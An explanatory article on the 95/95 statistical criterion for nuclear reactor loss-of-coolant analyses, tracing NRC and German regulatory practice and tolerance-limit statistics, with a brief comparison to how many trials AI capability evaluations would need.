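# The 95/95 criterion in nuclear safety analysis and what an equivalent would require of AI capability evaluations

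## Reactor safety limits and the calculations that test them

The 95/95 criterion is a standard of evidence for calculations of how a nuclear reactor would behave in an accident. An analyst must show, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of the possible outcomes stay below a safety limit. The criterion is best known for its use in analyzing the loss of cooling water through a broken pipe. It became more important after 1988, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rules to accept fully realistic calculations of that accident as an alternative to deliberately pessimistic ones. Developers who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities face a comparable problem, because they also have to use a limited number of trials to support a claim about what a model cannot do.

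### The accident and the limits

In a light-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel. The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a postulated pipe break that makes the reactor lose water faster than its normal supply can replace it. The US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), covers breaks of every size, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water escaping from both ends.

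The nuclear chain reaction stops early in such an accident, but the fuel stays hot because the radioactive products of fission keep decaying and releasing heat. Without water to remove this decay heat, the cladding would fail and the fuel could eventually melt. Reactors therefore have an emergency core cooling system, with tanks and pumps that force fresh water into the reactor. After a large break, the pressure collapses and much of the original water escapes as steam, in a phase called blowdown. Emergency water then refills the bottom of the reactor vessel before rising through the hot fuel in a phase called reflood. The cladding can reach one temperature peak during blowdown and others during reflood.

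Section 50.46(b) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.46(b), sets five conditions. Three are numerical:

- The peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the tubes reach anywhere, must not exceed 2200°F (about 1204°C).
- Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's original thickness.
- The hydrogen that the cladding gives off in reacting with water or steam must not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted.

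The other two require that the core keep a shape that water can still cool, and that cooling continue for as long as the decay heat lasts.

The reaction between hot zirconium and steam connects these numbers. It turns the metal into oxide, frees hydrogen and releases more heat. Heavily oxidized cladding is brittle. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, describes the outcome the agency wants to avoid, in which cladding shatters and lets much of the fuel out of the rod, so that the core loses its orderly arrangement and becomes much harder to cool. Analysts call the quantity they compare with a limit the figure of merit. They call the limit, which is fixed before the analysis, the acceptance limit. For most of what follows, the figure of merit is peak cladding temperature and the acceptance limit is 2200°F.

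### Computer codes and smaller experiments

All three numerical limits apply to calculated quantities, because nobody will sever the main pipe of a full-size power reactor to measure how hot the fuel gets. A reactor's owner instead uses a computer code to show compliance. The code divides the plant into small volumes, solves equations for the mass, energy and momentum of the water and steam in each, and advances through the accident in short time steps. Basic physics does not supply everything the code needs, so it also uses correlations, which are equations whose constants engineers have fitted to experiments over a limited range of conditions. One such correlation gives the rate at which heat passes from a hot tube into a mixture of steam and droplets.

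Analysts also check the finished code against experiments. Some experiments isolate a single process, while others imitate a whole accident in a reduced-scale facility. A code's errors at small scale may not match its errors for a real plant, as *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) shows. During a large break, escaping steam can sweep emergency water out through the break before it reaches the bottom of the vessel. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared a code named TRAC with measurements of this effect at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth scale, and then at full scale in a test facility. TRAC predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel at the small scales and too little at full scale. An analyst with only the small-scale data would have judged the code too optimistic about this process, when for a real plant it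 erred in the safe direction. Such a gap between calculation and reality is called a model discrepancy, and running the same code more times does not reduce it.

### Pessimistic and realistic calculations

One of two ways to handle an imperfect code is to make it err on the safe side throughout. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, took this approach after it opened a long rulemaking on emergency cooling on November 30, 1971 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The resulting rule took effect in January 1974, and its Appendix K listed the features an acceptable calculation had to contain. Analysts had to assume 1.2 times the decay heat given in the industry standard of the time. They could not model the cladding as returning to nucleate boiling, a very effective form of cooling in which bubbles form on a wet surface, even where the physics might allow it. Appendix K also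 prescribed how to treat the emergency water that steam sweeps out of the break.

If a calculation with all these pessimistic assumptions still gives a temperature below 2200°F, the plant complies. The calculation does not show how far its answer is from the real temperature. An early study, which Boyack and colleagues summarize, tried to measure that distance by removing five pessimistic assumptions one at a time and repeating the calculation. The peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700°F in total, while the peak during blowdown hardly changed. The margin was therefore very large in one phase of the accident and small in another, and the ordinary Appendix K result did not show this difference.

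Not every part of Appendix K was pessimistic. It listed the Dougall-Rohsenow heat-transfer correlation as acceptable, but later research showed that the correlation overstated cooling under certain conditions. According to the notice of the 1988 rule (Federal Register, 1988), the NRC removed the correlation from the list but let owners keep using it in models it had already approved, because pessimistic assumptions elsewhere more than offset the error. That decision was probably sound, but the NRC could reach it only by comparing the approved models with its own realistic codes.

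Those codes belong to the other approach, best-estimate calculation, which is meant to be realistic. In its guide to the 1988 rule, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the NRC asks that a model predict the mean of the experimental data instead of a bound on them. It uses "best estimate" to mean realistic, with no statistical meaning. A realistic answer can be too low as well as too high, so the rule requires the analyst to estimate the uncertainty in the result and allow for it when comparing the result with the limits. Engineers call this combination best estimate plus uncertainty, or BEPU.

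The NRC had also considered accepting realistic calculations and lowering the 2200°F and 17 percent limits to cover their uncertainty. Instead, it left the limits alone and put the caution into the uncertainty analysis. The ACRS (1988), its advisory committee on reactor safeguards, described this arrangement when it reviewed the final draft that May. The uncertainty analysis therefore had to provide caution that had previously come from pessimistic assumptions. However, Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) point out in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* that BEPU analyses are realistic about the physics but still make conservative assumptions about which safety equipment will be available.

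### Why the NRC changed the rule

The NRC's first reason was that experiments and code development since 1974 had shown that cladding temperatures in a real accident would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The old methods did not describe what would actually happen in a plant, and the agency thought they could lead to poorer designs and operating procedures for the cooling system.

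They also forced some plants to run at lower power, or with less freedom in how they arranged and used their fuel, because of limits that came from the calculation and not from any real danger. Westinghouse, with 47 plants of its design in operation, told the NRC that loss-of-coolant limits constrained most of them. The NRC estimated that a 5 percent increase in power would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement energy. The third reason was that, according to the NRC's guide, Appendix K drew skilled people's effort away from real safety questions and into analyses whose assumptions were "known to be nonphysical".

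One member of the public objected that the change was illegal because it rested on cost savings alone, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The Commission answered that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty shrinks. It added that resources used to preserve needless margin could do more for safety elsewhere, though it acknowledged that this benefit was hard to quantify. The Commission also argued in the Federal Register notice that a large pipe break is so unlikely that the choice between the two methods has little effect on public risk. This makes the realistic method easier to accept, but it also means that any gain in safety had to come from better use of people and fuel.

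Both methods remain legal in the United States, and the same reasoning about rare breaks has since been extended. The current proposal, in NRC (2026), is concrete.

[Correction: please delete the preceding sentence, beginning "On NRC (2026)", which is garbled. The paragraph continues here.]

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed letting owners analyze the largest breaks with a realistic calculation and no allowance for uncertainty. The existing requirement would still apply to smaller breaks. The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor change completed under the executive order behind the overhaul.

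### Outcomes, percentiles and samples

A realistic calculation yields a range of answers. The code gives the same temperature every time for the same inputs, but nobody knows exactly how well the fuel conducts heat, how unevenly the core produces power, or how fast water leaves the break. Suppose, for simplicity, that these uncertainties can combine in 1,000 equally likely ways and an analyst runs the code for each one. If 950 of the resulting peak temperatures lie below 1900°F and 50 lie above it, then 1900°F is the 95th percentile of the distribution. This is below the limit of 2200°F, so at least 95 percent of the outcomes meet the limit.

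Real codes are slow and there are too many possible combinations to run them all, so the analyst runs only a few. Suppose the analyst makes 20 random draws from the 1,000 combinations, with each combination equally likely on every draw, and takes the hottest result as a value that should lie above 95 percent of outcomes. This works if at least one draw comes from the hottest 50. The chance that all 20 miss them is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. If many analysts repeated the exercise, about 64 percent of them would obtain a high enough value, and that percentage is the procedure's confidence level. More runs would raise the confidence level but would not reveal a faulty correlation, because it would distort all 1,000 temperatures alike.

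Using the 95th percentile instead of the mean can change which phase of an accident looks most severe, as well as the size of the margin. In a demonstration for a Westinghouse plant, Boyack and colleagues obtained a mean peak temperature of 1272°F during blowdown and 994°F in the second part of reflood. At the 95th percentile the order reversed, with 1557°F in blowdown and 1572°F in the second part of reflood, because uncertainty grew as the accident went on. Both 95th-percentile values were far below the 2200°F limit.

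### The corresponding question for AI

A capability evaluation, as the term is used here, tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network without human help. Testers typically give the model a number of tasks and count its successes, so the success rate can serve as the figure of merit. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, and it corresponds to the acceptance limit. To claim that a model falls below such a threshold as explicitly as a reactor analyst would, a developer would need to run enough tests, and statistics can determine how many. The tests would also need to sample the situations and methods that matter once people use the model, which running more tests cannot guarantee.

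## What "95 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" says

The phrase contains two percentages because chance affects a reactor analysis in two ways. The first 95 percent, called coverage, concerns the range of outcomes that the uncertain inputs can produce. The second, called confidence, concerns the sampling error that arises because the analyst can run only a few of the possible cases.

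### The formal criterion

Let Y be the calculated peak cladding temperature and L the acceptance limit of 2200°F. An analyst who knew the whole distribution of Y would only have to show that Pr(Y < L), the probability that Y is below L, is at least 0.95. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a monograph from Spain's nuclear regulator, places a second probability around this one to allow for the limited number of runs:

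Conf{ Pr(Y < L) ≥ 0.95 } ≥ 0.95

The inner probability is taken over the uncertain inputs to the calculation, and the outer one, the confidence, is taken over all the random samples the analyst might have drawn.

This notation is a little loose. The true share of outcomes below 2200°F is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it, so it cannot be above 0.95 in one sample and below it in the next. The bound that the analyst calculates, U, does change from sample to sample. Strictly, the requirement applies to the procedure for calculating U, which must, in at least 95 percent of samples, give a U above at least 95 percent of the outcomes. The calculation passes if U is below L.

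In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely combinations of inputs, the 95th percentile was 1900°F. If many analysts each drew a sample and applied a valid 95/95 procedure, at least 95 percent of them would report a bound of 1900°F or more. The others would report a lower bound and could not tell from their own results that it was too low. Their error would be harmless here because the true percentile is well below the 2200°F limit. But if a plant's true 95th percentile were 2250°F, an unlucky sample could lead the regulator to accept a calculation that should fail.

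Authors differ on which of the two numbers to write first. Mendizábal Sanz puts coverage first. *Applying Statistics* (Lurie, Abramson and Vail, 2011), a handbook for the NRC's staff, puts confidence first, so its 90/99 interval contains at least 99 percent of a population with 90 percent confidence. The order does not matter for 95/95, which the handbook describes as the usual specification at the NRC, but it would for any criterion with two unequal numbers.

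### Equivalent forms

Engineers also state the criterion as a requirement that the 95th percentile be below 2200°F, with 95 percent confidence. Equivalently, the probability of exceeding the limit must be no more than 5 percent, again with 95 percent confidence. In reactor work, they most often state it in terms of U, which statisticians call an upper tolerance limit. The criterion then requires a 95/95 upper tolerance limit below L.

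These all express the same requirement, but they involve different work. An analyst can bound the probability of exceeding the limit by marking each run as a pass or a fail and counting the fails. Bounding the percentile requires the temperatures themselves and produces a temperature that can be compared with 2200°F. Mendizábal Sanz points out that every method of one kind has a counterpart in the other, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

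The pass-or-fail version has an advantage when there are several limits. Suppose 4 percent of outcomes exceed the temperature limit and a different 4 percent exceed the oxidation limit. Each quantity meets its own limit in at least 95 percent of outcomes, yet 8 percent of outcomes break one limit or the other. The probability of breaking at least one limit describes this situation, which a single percentile cannot do. An analyst who prefers a single number can divide each quantity by its limit and keep the largest ratio, which is below 1 exactly when the outcome meets every limit. Mendizábal Sanz considers the joint requirement safer for a regulator, since a design that meets it also meets each separate requirement at the same level, and the reverse is not true.

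### Unlimited runs

The confidence level is needed only because the number of runs is finite. Mendizábal Sanz shows this with outcomes that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For such outcomes, the number of standard deviations between the sample mean and a 95/95 upper limit depends on the sample size. It is about 2.38 for 20 runs, 1.92 for 100 and 1.73 for 1,000. As the sample grows, it approaches 1.645, the value for the 95th percentile itself.

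Suppose that the sample has a mean of 1500°F and a standard deviation of 200°F whatever its size. The 95th percentile is then 1829°F, and the tolerance limit is 1976°F after 20 runs, 1885°F after 100 and 1845°F after 1,000. The limit falls from almost 150°F above the percentile to 16°F above it because the analyst knows more about the distribution after more runs.

With unlimited runs the penalty would disappear, because the analyst could read off the 95th percentile directly. The criterion would then reduce to Pr(Y < L) ≥ 0.95. Analysts can come close to this in practice when a code is fast enough to run a very large number of times. Five percent of the outcomes would still lie above 1829°F, because more runs don't reduce the uncertainty about the inputs.

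### Tolerance limits and their neighbors

Several other statistical limits are also labeled "95 percent", and it is easy to use the wrong one for the criterion. Data from Lurie and colleagues illustrate the differences. The natural uranium concentrations in 41 wells in one neighborhood have a mean of 0.2683 parts per million (ppm) and a standard deviation of 0.1747 ppm. If the concentrations follow a normal distribution, these data give the following upper limits.

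| Upper limit | What it is meant to lie above | Value (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent confidence limit for the mean | The average of all wells in the neighborhood | 0.31 |
| 95 percent prediction limit | The concentration in one further well | 0.57 |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | The concentrations in at least 95 percent of all wells | 0.64 |
| 95 percent Bayesian credible bound on the 95th percentile | The 95th percentile, given the data and a prior opinion | 0.64 with a neutral prior |

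The confidence limit for the mean is by far the lowest, and 11 of the 41 wells exceed it, which is possible because it bounds only the average. With more data it would approach the average, whereas the tolerance limit would approach the 95th percentile. An analyst who compared a confidence limit for the mean peak temperature with 2200°F could approve a design in which a large minority of outcomes exceeded that temperature.

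A one-sided tolerance limit is a confidence limit on a percentile of the population instead of the mean, as *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) explains. So any sound method of putting an upper confidence limit on the 95th percentile also produces a tolerance limit. Textbooks often contrast tolerance limits with confidence limits, as Lurie and colleagues do, which can mislead readers.

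A Bayesian analyst describes the unknown percentile with a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses opinion before the data arrive, and updates it with the measurements. The credible bound is the value that the 95th percentile lies below with 95 percent probability, given the prior and the measurements. A standard neutral prior for normal data gives a bound of 0.64 ppm, the same as the tolerance limit. If the prior instead carries as much weight as 41 additional wells with the same spread but an average of only 0.20 ppm, the bound falls to about 0.58 ppm without any new measurements. That lower value is reasonable if the prior is sound, but if the prior is too optimistic, the bound may fall below the true percentile in more than 5 percent of samples, and then it is no longer a 95/95 tolerance limit.

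Even without a strong prior, a Bayesian bound can fail to achieve its stated confidence. Pourmohamad and colleagues construct a distribution for the percentile without assuming any particular shape for the population. A setting called the learning rate controls how narrow this distribution is, and a poor setting makes the bounds too tight or too loose. To choose it, they draw many new samples from the original data, count how often the resulting bound covers the percentile, and adjust the learning rate until that frequency matches the stated confidence. This procedure treats the original data as the true population, so its accuracy depends on how well the data represent that population.

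For computer runs that either pass or fail, the Bayesian and ordinary answers are very close. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) considers N runs that all stay within the limit. The ordinary confidence that at least 95 percent of outcomes are acceptable is then 1 − 0.95^N, and the Bayesian probability is 1 − 0.95^(N+1). With 20 runs, these are 64 percent and 66 percent. They differ because the Bayesian calculation uses a prior that treats every possible share of acceptable outcomes as equally likely, which here has the same effect as one extra successful run.

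For the wells, the assumption of a normal distribution matters more than any of this, and it is doubtful. Three of the 41 wells (7 percent) exceed the tolerance limit of 0.64 ppm, and a normal curve with this mean and spread would give about 6 percent of wells a negative concentration. A method that uses only the ranks of the measurements avoids the assumption but needs more data. With 41 wells, the highest concentration in the sample, 0.750 ppm, lies above the neighborhood's 95th percentile with only 88 percent confidence.

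### Merging the two uncertainties

The prediction limit in the table is lower than the tolerance limit because it combines the uncertainty from the sample with the uncertainty in a new outcome. It must lie above one new outcome with 95 percent probability when both the sample and the outcome are random, which means its coverage must average at least 95 percent over all samples. A 95/95 tolerance limit treats the two uncertainties separately, requiring coverage of at least 95 percent in 95 of every 100 samples.

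Suppose an analyst makes 19 runs and uses the hottest as the bound. If the analyst made one more run, each of the 20 results would be equally likely to be the hottest, so the new one would have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the bound. The hottest of 19 runs is therefore a valid 95 percent prediction limit. However, the chance that all 19 runs miss the hottest 5 percent of outcomes is 0.95 to the 19th power, or about 38 percent, so more than a third of analysts who worked this way would report a bound below the 95th percentile. The chance of exceeding the bound, averaged over all analysts, would still be 5 percent because many of the others would report bounds far above the 95th percentile.

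Mendizábal Sanz recommends the separated form to regulators for this reason. If both forms use 0.95, the separated form is stricter except for very unusual distributions, because the coverage that 95 percent of samples achieve is normally lower than the average coverage. A regulator could instead merge the uncertainties and demand 98 or 99 percent, which might require a similar number of runs. But the separated form still fits a regulator's position better, because the regulator usually sees only one sample for a given plant, and the lucky samples that other analysts might have drawn don't make up for an unlucky one.

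### The default hypothesis

Statistical tests begin with a default, or null, hypothesis and reject it only if the data contradict it strongly enough. For the 95/95 criterion, the default is that the plant does not meet the criterion, so the owner has to supply enough evidence to show that it does.

Lurie and colleagues explain the reason under the heading "Guilty until found innocent". Their example is a security system that must locate intruders within an average of 10 seconds. If the test presumes that the system complies, the director of security benefits from few trials and erratic equipment, because both make a violation hard to prove. They therefore reverse the test, so that it presumes an average of, say, 10.1 seconds and the director has to show that the true average is lower. The director then benefits from many trials and consistent equipment. They apply the same reversal to a plant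 that processes nuclear material, which must show that it would detect the loss of a given quantity. They also apply it to the release of a decontaminated site, where the owner must show that radiation is significantly below the permitted level.

Suppose that all 20 reactor runs from the earlier example stay below 2200°F. If the default were that the plant complies, it would pass, because the result doesn't contradict that assumption. Even a single run below the limit would be enough. With the default reversed, the plant passes only if a plant that narrowly fails the criterion would be unlikely to produce the same result. A plant with 5 percent of its outcomes above the limit would produce 20 good runs about 36 percent of the time. The criterion allows at most a 5 percent chance of passing such a plant, so 20 good runs are far from sufficient.

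Neither passing nor failing the test proves whether a plant is safe. A safe plant may fail only because the owner made too few runs or drew an unlucky sample, and Pál and Makai note that some probability of an unsafe state remains even if every calculated result is safe. The 5 percent risk is the highest chance that a design that does not meet the criterion would pass the test. It differs from the share of approved designs that do not meet the criterion, which depends on how many poor designs owners submit. If every submitted design were sound, that share would be zero.

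### Common misreadings

The 5 percent applies only after a serious accident has begun, so it does not mean that the regulator allows 5 percent of reactors to melt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes such analyses as predictions of how a plant responds to "postulated initiating events", alone or together with further postulated failures. An analyst studying a pipe break assumes that the pipe has broken and does not multiply by the probability of a break. As a hypothetical example, if a particular break happened once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, a 5 percent chance of then exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it once in 2 million years.

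Even that would overstate the danger, because the calculation assumes an unusually bad version of the accident. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the analyst must search for the break size and location that give the highest cladding temperature, and assume the worst single equipment failure. Five percent is also only an upper limit. In the Westinghouse demonstration that Boyack and colleagues described, the higher of the two 95th-percentile temperatures was 1572°F, so the share of outcomes above 2200°F must have been much smaller than 5 percent.

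An outcome above the limit does not necessarily melt the fuel or release radioactivity, because regulators set acceptance limits below the point where they expect damage to begin. Mendizábal Sanz calls the distance between the two the barrier margin. Zirconium melts at roughly 3360°F (1850°C), far above the limit, although the cladding can become dangerously brittle long before it melts. The cladding is also only one barrier, and radioactive material that escapes from the fuel still has to get out of the containment building to reach the public. The IAEA's guide distinguishes safety criteria that directly concern the radiological consequences of an accident from those that concern the integrity of the barriers. The limit on cladding temperature is of the second kind, so a calculation of peak temperature cannot by itself give the probability of a release.

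The criterion also does not show that a plant is "95 percent safe", because it gives only a pass or a fail for one calculated quantity in one postulated accident. Plants with tolerance limits of 2190°F and 1600°F both pass, though the second has far more margin. Mendizábal Sanz proposes measuring margin by the probability of staying below the regulatory limit, which would distinguish the two plants. But that probability would still come from a calculation for a single accident, and judging the safety of the whole plant requires considering many accidents and how often each is likely to occur.

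The product of the two numbers, 0.9025, is the lowest possible chance that a new outcome falls below a 95/95 bound. Some readers therefore conclude that 95/95 offers only about 90 percent assurance. But the chance would be that low only if the bound covered exactly 95 percent of outcomes in the 95 percent of samples that succeed, and none in the rest, which does not happen in real procedures. A common way to meet the criterion is to make 59 runs and use the hottest result as the bound. A 60th run would then have a 1 in 60 chance of exceeding the bound, so the average coverage is 98.3 percent. For normal data and a sample of 20, Mendizábal Sanz calculates an average of 98.4 percent. The product is thus a very pessimistic estimate of the chance that a new outcome falls below the bound, and that chance is used to define a prediction limit, not the 95/95 criterion.

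The last misreading is potentially the most dangerous, because it makes the bound seem to cover more than it does. A 95/95 result for a broken pipe does not apply to a loss of electrical power, or to a broken pipe with more equipment failures than the analyst assumed. It may not even apply to everything that could happen in the analyzed accident. Pál and Makai distinguish between inputs, which the analyst varies, and latent data, which the analyst holds fixed for the time being. They leave it to engineering judgment which quantities to treat as inputs and how far each may vary. An outcome that requires a latent value to change, or an input to go beyond its range, is outside the distribution, so neither the 95 percent nor the 5 percent includes it.

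Regulators rely on analyses of a few accidents to cover many others. They sort possible accidents into categories and choose a few in each that should be more severe than the rest. If they choose correctly, a plant that copes with the chosen accidents will also cope with the others in the category. That conclusion depends on the regulator's knowledge of how accidents develop, and simulating the chosen accidents more times cannot show whether the choice was right.

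## How the two numbers entered nuclear regulation

The US rule on emergency cooling, Section 50.46(a)(1)(i), requires a reactor owner who uses a realistic calculation to account for its uncertainty so that "there is a high level of probability that the criteria would not be exceeded". The eCFR text, which the NRC last amended in 2007, gives no percentage for this probability and does not mention confidence levels. The NRC's staff supplied a percentage in guidance, and the confidence level came with particular methods of calculation.

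### The guide of 1989

The staff had already been moving toward a statistical treatment. According to the NRC's *Statistical Methods for ECCS Analysis*, a 1978 list of technical tasks included a statistical assessment of how certain the 2200°F limit was. In 1983 the staff told the Commission that companies could use statistical analysis to justify dropping pessimistic assumptions, as long as they kept those that Appendix K required. The 1988 rule removed that restriction for owners who chose the realistic method.

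In its 1989 guide to the new rule, Regulatory Guide 1.157, the NRC accepts 95 percent as a high probability. It mainly cites consistency with engineering practice in similar regulatory questions, where the staff had already accepted many quantities at that level. It does not derive the figure from the consequences or frequency of accidents. The guide is not binding, so an owner may propose another approach and try to persuade the staff that it satisfies the rule.

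The guide offers a simple way to reach the 95 percent level. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the peak temperature, justifies the choice, estimates the mean and standard deviation, and treats these estimates as the true values. If the distribution is normal, the analyst may add two standard deviations to the mean. The 95th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the NRC intended the extra as a margin for uncertainty in the distribution. The NRC notes that more detailed methods may need confidence levels but that this one does not.

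The cushion does not depend on the number of runs. In the earlier example, with a mean of 1500°F and a standard deviation of 200°F, the guide's method gives 1900°F after any number of runs, while the 95/95 tolerance limit falls from almost 1980°F after 20 runs to about 1845°F after 1,000. For normally distributed data, the two methods agree at roughly 70 runs. The guide's method is more lenient than 95/95 with fewer runs and stricter with more.

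The staff accepted other simplifications because they considered a fully rigorous treatment "neither practical nor required". An owner may evaluate the 95 percent level for the worst break alone, after showing that its uncertainty is at least as large as that for the other breaks. The owner need not calculate separate probabilities for the oxidation and hydrogen limits if it can show that meeting the temperature limit ensures at least the same probability of meeting those two. However, the NRC asks for more care in choosing and justifying the distribution as the result approaches 2200°F.

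### The older criterion for boiling

The guide's main precedent is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, a measure of how close the fuel is to losing its normal cooling. If the cladding gives off too much heat for the surrounding flow and pressure, a film of steam replaces the bubbles of nucleate boiling on its surface. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the cladding gets much hotter and may fail. The critical heat flux is the heat flow per unit area at which this happens. The ratio is the predicted critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux, so a value of 2 means that the fuel could give off twice as much heat before the film is predicted to form.

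The NRC uses both numbers for this phenomenon. Its *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a chapter of the plan NRC staff use to review applications, describes an acceptable design as one with at least a 95 percent probability, at the 95 percent confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod does not undergo the transition. The criterion applies to normal operation and to disturbances expected during a plant's life. It therefore protects against a fairly mild outcome, damage to some fuel, in fairly common events. The 1989 guide carried the 95 percent probability over unchanged to a much rarer and more serious accident.

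The confidence level accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the limit from a finite number of experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers heat model fuel bundles in 100 tests until nucleate boiling breaks down. They divide each measured critical heat flux by the value their correlation predicts, and the results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08. For 100 observations, the lower 95/95 limit lies about 1.92 standard deviations below the mean, at 1.00 − 1.92 × 0.08, or about 0.85. Breakdown should therefore almost always occur at or above 85 percent of the predicted heat flux, so the reactor must keep the ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux above 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.18. With only 20 tests, the multiplier would be about 2.4 and the required ratio about 1.24, so the designer would have to run the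 fuel at lower power.

A reactor needs more margin than this example suggests, because its power, coolant flow and temperature are also uncertain, and the review plan calls for treating those uncertainties at the 95/95 level. The result can also depend on the grid a computer model uses to divide up the core. In the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, which assessed a statistical method from the reactor company NuScale, the staff judged that the choice of grid could shift the result by about 1 percent. They did not require a separate allowance because NuScale showed that its chosen grid consistently erred on the safe side by about that much.

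The review plan also accepts an alternative criterion, that at least 99.9 percent of the fuel rods in the core avoid the transition. The NRC notes that designers of pressurized-water reactors typically use the 95/95 criterion and designers of boiling-water reactors the 99.9 percent criterion. The 99.9 percent criterion counts rods across the whole core, while the 95/95 criterion gives a probability for the hottest rod, so one is not simply a stricter form of the other. In a core of 50,000 rods, the 99.9 percent criterion would allow 50 to lose nucleate boiling.

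A 95/95 limit for boiling also uses a different kind of sample from a 95/95 limit for a pipe break. Each boiling test compares a prediction with a measurement, so the standard deviation of 0.08 includes the correlation's errors, at least for bundles and conditions like those in the tests. In a pipe-break analysis, each member of the sample is the output of a computer code. The code's errors affect the spread of results only if the analyst represents them as uncertain inputs.

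### The German method

The two-standard-deviation method requires assuming a distribution for peak temperatures, and nobody knows the true one. Analysts can avoid the assumption by using one of the highest results from a random sample of runs as the bound. The number of runs then depends on the coverage and the confidence level, so the analyst has to specify both.

GRS, a German organization for research on reactor safety, developed an influential method of this kind. As Kloos and Pointner (2016) explain in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, the analyst first identifies the important uncertainties and gives each a range, a probability distribution and, where necessary, a dependence on other inputs. The analyst then varies all the inputs at once by simple random sampling and runs the code for each set of values. The calculation passes if a 95/95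 upper tolerance limit for the peak cladding temperature does not exceed 1200°C (2192°F). This is almost the same as the American temperature limit, but the German criterion itself included the confidence level.

Kloos and Pointner list France, Lithuania, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States among the other countries where analysts use random sampling and statistical methods for such accidents. In Spain, Mendizábal Sanz calls 95/95 the standard tolerance level. So the numbers are common internationally, although regulators can disagree about which temperature they apply to.

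Experts in Germany had such a disagreement. Analysts there applied the criterion to a single imaginary fuel rod with a deliberately severe power profile. Critics questioned whether this rod really gave the highest temperature in the core, and the country's reactor safety commission suggested a more realistic analysis of all the high-power rods, about 2,000 to 3,000 of them. The strictest version would require, at the 95/95 level, that none of them exceed 1200°C. That would take at least 59 runs, each covering thousands of rods, which Kloos and Pointner considered too much computation to be practical. The commission therefore proposed a weaker criterion that allows one rod to exceed the limit.

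Kloos and Pointner calculate that this change reduces the minimum from 59 runs to 9. If rods exceed the limit independently of one another and there is a 70 percent chance that none does, there is about a 25 percent chance that exactly one does, so the chance that at most one does is about 95 percent. An analyst therefore needs to show only a 70 percent chance that no rod exceeds the limit, with the same 95 percent confidence.

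The independence assumption is doubtful. All the rods are in the same accident and depend on the same emergency water, and an error in the code's heat-transfer equations would affect them all. If these shared factors are unfavorable, many rods could exceed the limit together. In an extreme case, there might be a 70 percent chance that no rod exceeds 1200°C and a 30 percent chance that hundreds do. Such a core would meet the 70 percent requirement but badly fail the criterion that the requirement was supposed to establish. The saving in computer time depends on the independence assumption, which the nominal 95/95 level does not reveal.

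### The approval of ASTRUM

In the United States, Westinghouse submitted a random-sampling method called the Automated Statistical Treatment of Uncertainty Method (ASTRUM) to the NRC in June 2003, and the NRC approved it in November 2004. Westinghouse's earlier method had used the computer code to construct a response surface, a simpler formula that imitates the code, and had then sampled the formula many times. ASTRUM instead samples the code's own results, and it also needs fewer assumptions. Westinghouse had previously agreed to check for each plant that one group of uncertainties followed a normal distribution, but the check became unnecessary once each run drew those conditions at random.

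According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004), Westinghouse chose the 95/95 level, which takes 124 runs because the method bounds three quantities together. The NRC found that this choice satisfied the rule. Westinghouse's choice of method thus brought the confidence level into an approved analysis without changing the rule's wording.

ASTRUM also changed what the 95 percent coverage refers to. The 1989 guide had described a calculation for the worst break. In ASTRUM, each run draws the type of break at random, with equal chances of a complete break and a split in the side of the pipe. For a split, it also draws the size, from one square foot up to twice the pipe's cross-section. If temperatures exceeded the 2200°F limit in 40 percent of cases involving the most dangerous tenth of these breaks, and in no other cases, only 4 percent of all outcomes would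 exceed the limit. The plant would then meet the coverage requirement, even though coverage for the most dangerous breaks would be only 60 percent.

The staff accepted this treatment of break size. It is reasonable if the sampled sizes represent the breaks that could occur, but an ASTRUM result does not necessarily give 95 percent coverage for every break.

### Why the NRC stopped at 95 percent

In its 2004 evaluation, the NRC justifies 95 percent more fully than in the 1989 guide, though still in only a few sentences. It reasons that the analysis already assumes one piece of safety equipment has failed, and that at this level uncertainty in the calculation is no longer "a dominant contributor" to the reliability of the emergency cooling system. It concludes that a safe design doesn't need a higher probability. There is little point in refining a temperature calculation if the pumps are much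 more likely to fail, but the NRC gives no figures, and its claim depends on them.

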